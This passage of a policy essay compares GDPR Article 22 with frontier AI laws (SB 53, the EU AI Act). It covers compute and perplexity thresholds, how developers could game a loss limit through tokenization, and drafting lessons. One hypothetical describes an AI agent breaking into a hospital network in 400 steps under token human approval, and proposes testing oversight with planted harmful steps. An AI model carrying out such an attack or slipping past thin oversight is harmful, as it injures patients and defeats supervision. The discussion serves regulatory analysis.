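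The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, rather than by a fixed score. The definition therefore updates as models improve, but a model that was dangerous enough to regulate in 2025 may later fall outside it while remaining just as dangerous.

Outsiders also have trouble checking capability. METR, which evaluates frontier models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers. That is a better reason than Uber had for withholding its records, but in both cases the public has to trust the company about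 the most important facts.

Compute and revenue determine which companies SB 53 covers, and the definition of harm determines which risks those companies must assess. This is a sensible division because a regulator can apply a numerical threshold quickly, while the definition of harm keeps companies focused on the law's purpose.

In the Austrian job-seeker case, the data protection authority objected that nobody outside the employment service could enforce its internal guidelines. The duty to follow a published framework improves on this. In California, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most 1 million dollars per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company with this duty. Under the AI Act, a developer with 10 billion euros in turnover could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or 300 million euros.

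### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed another number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model's loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

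In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

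Perplexity has one advantage over a compute threshold. If better software lets a developer train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computation, the perplexity does not change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shared Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic was also concerned that developers could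 spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's reply that support his main point. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

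A frontier AI rule based on pretraining loss would have the same weakness as the German rule on "probability values", which missed a language model that recommends refusal in prose. Both measure a step that used to lead to the result. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had hardly better pretraining loss than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier, so the measure would have missed most of the company's progress in that period. Pretraining then began to matter again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. So a measure can go from nearly useless to informative within a year, and could go back again.

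The number also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,625, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. A developer close to a limit could move away from it by using longer tokens, without making its model less capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

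Kaplan's reply is convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone, but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which also includes unspecified "other measurements". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests some, though for public tracking instead of limits. They cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Perplexity's main attraction is that outsiders can easily check it, which would not be true of any of these measurements.

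### Drafting lessons from the older clauses

Data protection law restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the presence of a person could remove a duty. California's definition of catastrophic risk repeats part of this mistake. It includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network in 400 steps, and a person approves them in eight batches of 50, spending ten seconds on each batch. The developer could argue that its framework did not have to consider such attacks because a person supervised them.

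Legislators included the phrase so that developers would not have to answer for every criminal who uses a model as an ordinary tool. But the definition already requires the model to contribute materially to the harm, which excludes most of those cases. The AI Act's rule on human oversight is a better pattern, because its duties still apply when a person reviews the output. A law could also require the developer to measure the oversight, for instance by planting harmful steps among the 400 and counting how many the supervisor stops.

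The dispute over the word "decision" suggests that frontier AI rules should name the company that has each duty. Article 22 left open whether the credit bureau or the lender had decided, and it took OQ years to find out. A frontier model may pass from its developer to a company that retrains it, a cloud provider that runs it and a business that builds a product on it. SB 53 is clear about the company that trained the model, but the company that retrains it is a harder case. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the retraining company becomes responsible as a provider if its changes take more than a third of the original computation. For the invented large model, a third is 4 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^25 operations to change it, three times the amount that makes a new model a systemic risk, and still not count as its provider. The original developer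 would have the duties but might know nothing about the changes, much as OQ's lender could not explain its own refusal.

Article 22's phrase "similarly significantly affects" has wide reach, but companies cannot tell in advance what it covers. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does better by stating the harm. Its definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage. If a model helps 1,000 fraudsters steal 2 million dollars each, the total is 2 billion dollars, but the definition may not apply because of the single-incident requirement. Article 22 has the same gap for a pricing model that overcharges a million customers by two euros each. The next definition should state whether small harms are added together.

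The German phrase "probability value" suggests that when a rule relies on a measurable proxy, someone needs the power to change it. A proxy such as a score, a compute threshold or a perplexity limit is useful because a company can apply it without a lawyer, but at some point it will stop tracking the danger. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to change the compute threshold. California's legislators considered letting the Attorney General adjust the definitions but removed that power to address opposition concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from 100 million to 500 million dollars.

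Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the first assessment is due by 1 January 2027, and another is due every year after that.

A power to revise a rule also needs a deadline. The Court of Justice took 29 years to interpret "logic involved", and the Commission reviewed the GDPR twice without proposing any change to Article 22. California sets a date for recommending changes, but only the Legislature can act on the recommendation. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself but has no deadline, because it must do so only "when necessary". A good clause would set a deadline for a body that can change the threshold, and specify a change that takes effect if that body doesn't decide in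 time.

An annual review may also be too slow. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025, so a limit set 0.1 below the current level would have lasted four and a half years. At the rate since February 2026, about 0.156 a year, it would last less than eight months.

The AI Act has had a problem like the one South Africa has had with "appropriate measures". Section 71 of POPIA left these measures to codes of conduct, and Leipsig found no code that specified them. The AI Act relied on technical standards to detail its rules on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and the standards were late. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that delays in standards, guidance and national authorities pushed the rules back to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in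 regulated products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for credit scoring would have started to apply.

The rules on human oversight will therefore not apply to the bank's scoring model in Case C until December 2027, 16 months after the original date. When a duty depends on a document that someone else will write, the drafter should include a simpler rule that applies until the document exists.

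### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious objection to these lessons is that Article 22 and the frontier laws serve different purposes. Article 22 mostly helps individuals after a decision has gone against them, such as a bank refusing a loan, and it covers every organisation that automates serious decisions. The frontier laws bind a few companies before they release a model. Much of what went wrong with Article 22 came from the number of banks and applicants. Nobody could watch thousands of loan officers, and most applicants did not know they had grounds to complain. A frontier regulator supervises few enough companies to visit them all.

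This objection weakens the lesson about use more than it weakens the other lessons. Sham reviews are easier to find when there are few companies, but only if the regulator may look at the records. California dropped its independent audits, and METR's report on Anthropic suggests how much an outside assessor may have to leave out. Article 22 also did more than provide a remedy after the fact, since Austria's data protection authority used it to ban the job-seeker scores before the employment service had fully introduced them.

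A more serious objection is that vague duties may suit lending better than frontier AI. In lending, a vague phrase can be useful because courts see many cases and gradually settle what it means. That took 28 years for "decision", but OQ could still get an answer. A frontier law may have no cases before the first disaster, and a judgment afterwards would come too late for the victims. Even a duty that companies usually obey may not be enough. Suppose ten developers release four models each in a year, and each release has a 95 percent chance of complying with a vague safety duty. The chance that all 40 comply is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. Most breaches would do no harm, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once others have copied its weights, whereas a bank that makes 500 bad decisions out of 10,000 can correct them.

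This is a good argument for precise rules, but the perplexity figures show how they fail, since an exact limit of 0.89 would have stopped the wrong model. The reasonable conclusion is that a frontier law needs a number to determine which companies have duties and a stated harm to judge whether those duties are adequate, and that the regulator should be free to act on the harm when the number fails to capture it. The Commission's power to designate models below its threshold comes closest to this. Its drawback, as with other broad powers, is that a developer just below 10^25 operations cannot be sure what the Commission will do.

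The incentives to avoid the rules also differ. A bank loses nothing by adding a token human reviewer, but a developer that trains a weaker model to stay below a threshold loses customers to its rivals. Frontier triggers should therefore be harder to avoid than the "solely" automated test, but only while the amount of training tracks ability. Once distillation or extra attempts at answer time give a company the same ability with less training, it can stay below the threshold without losing customers.
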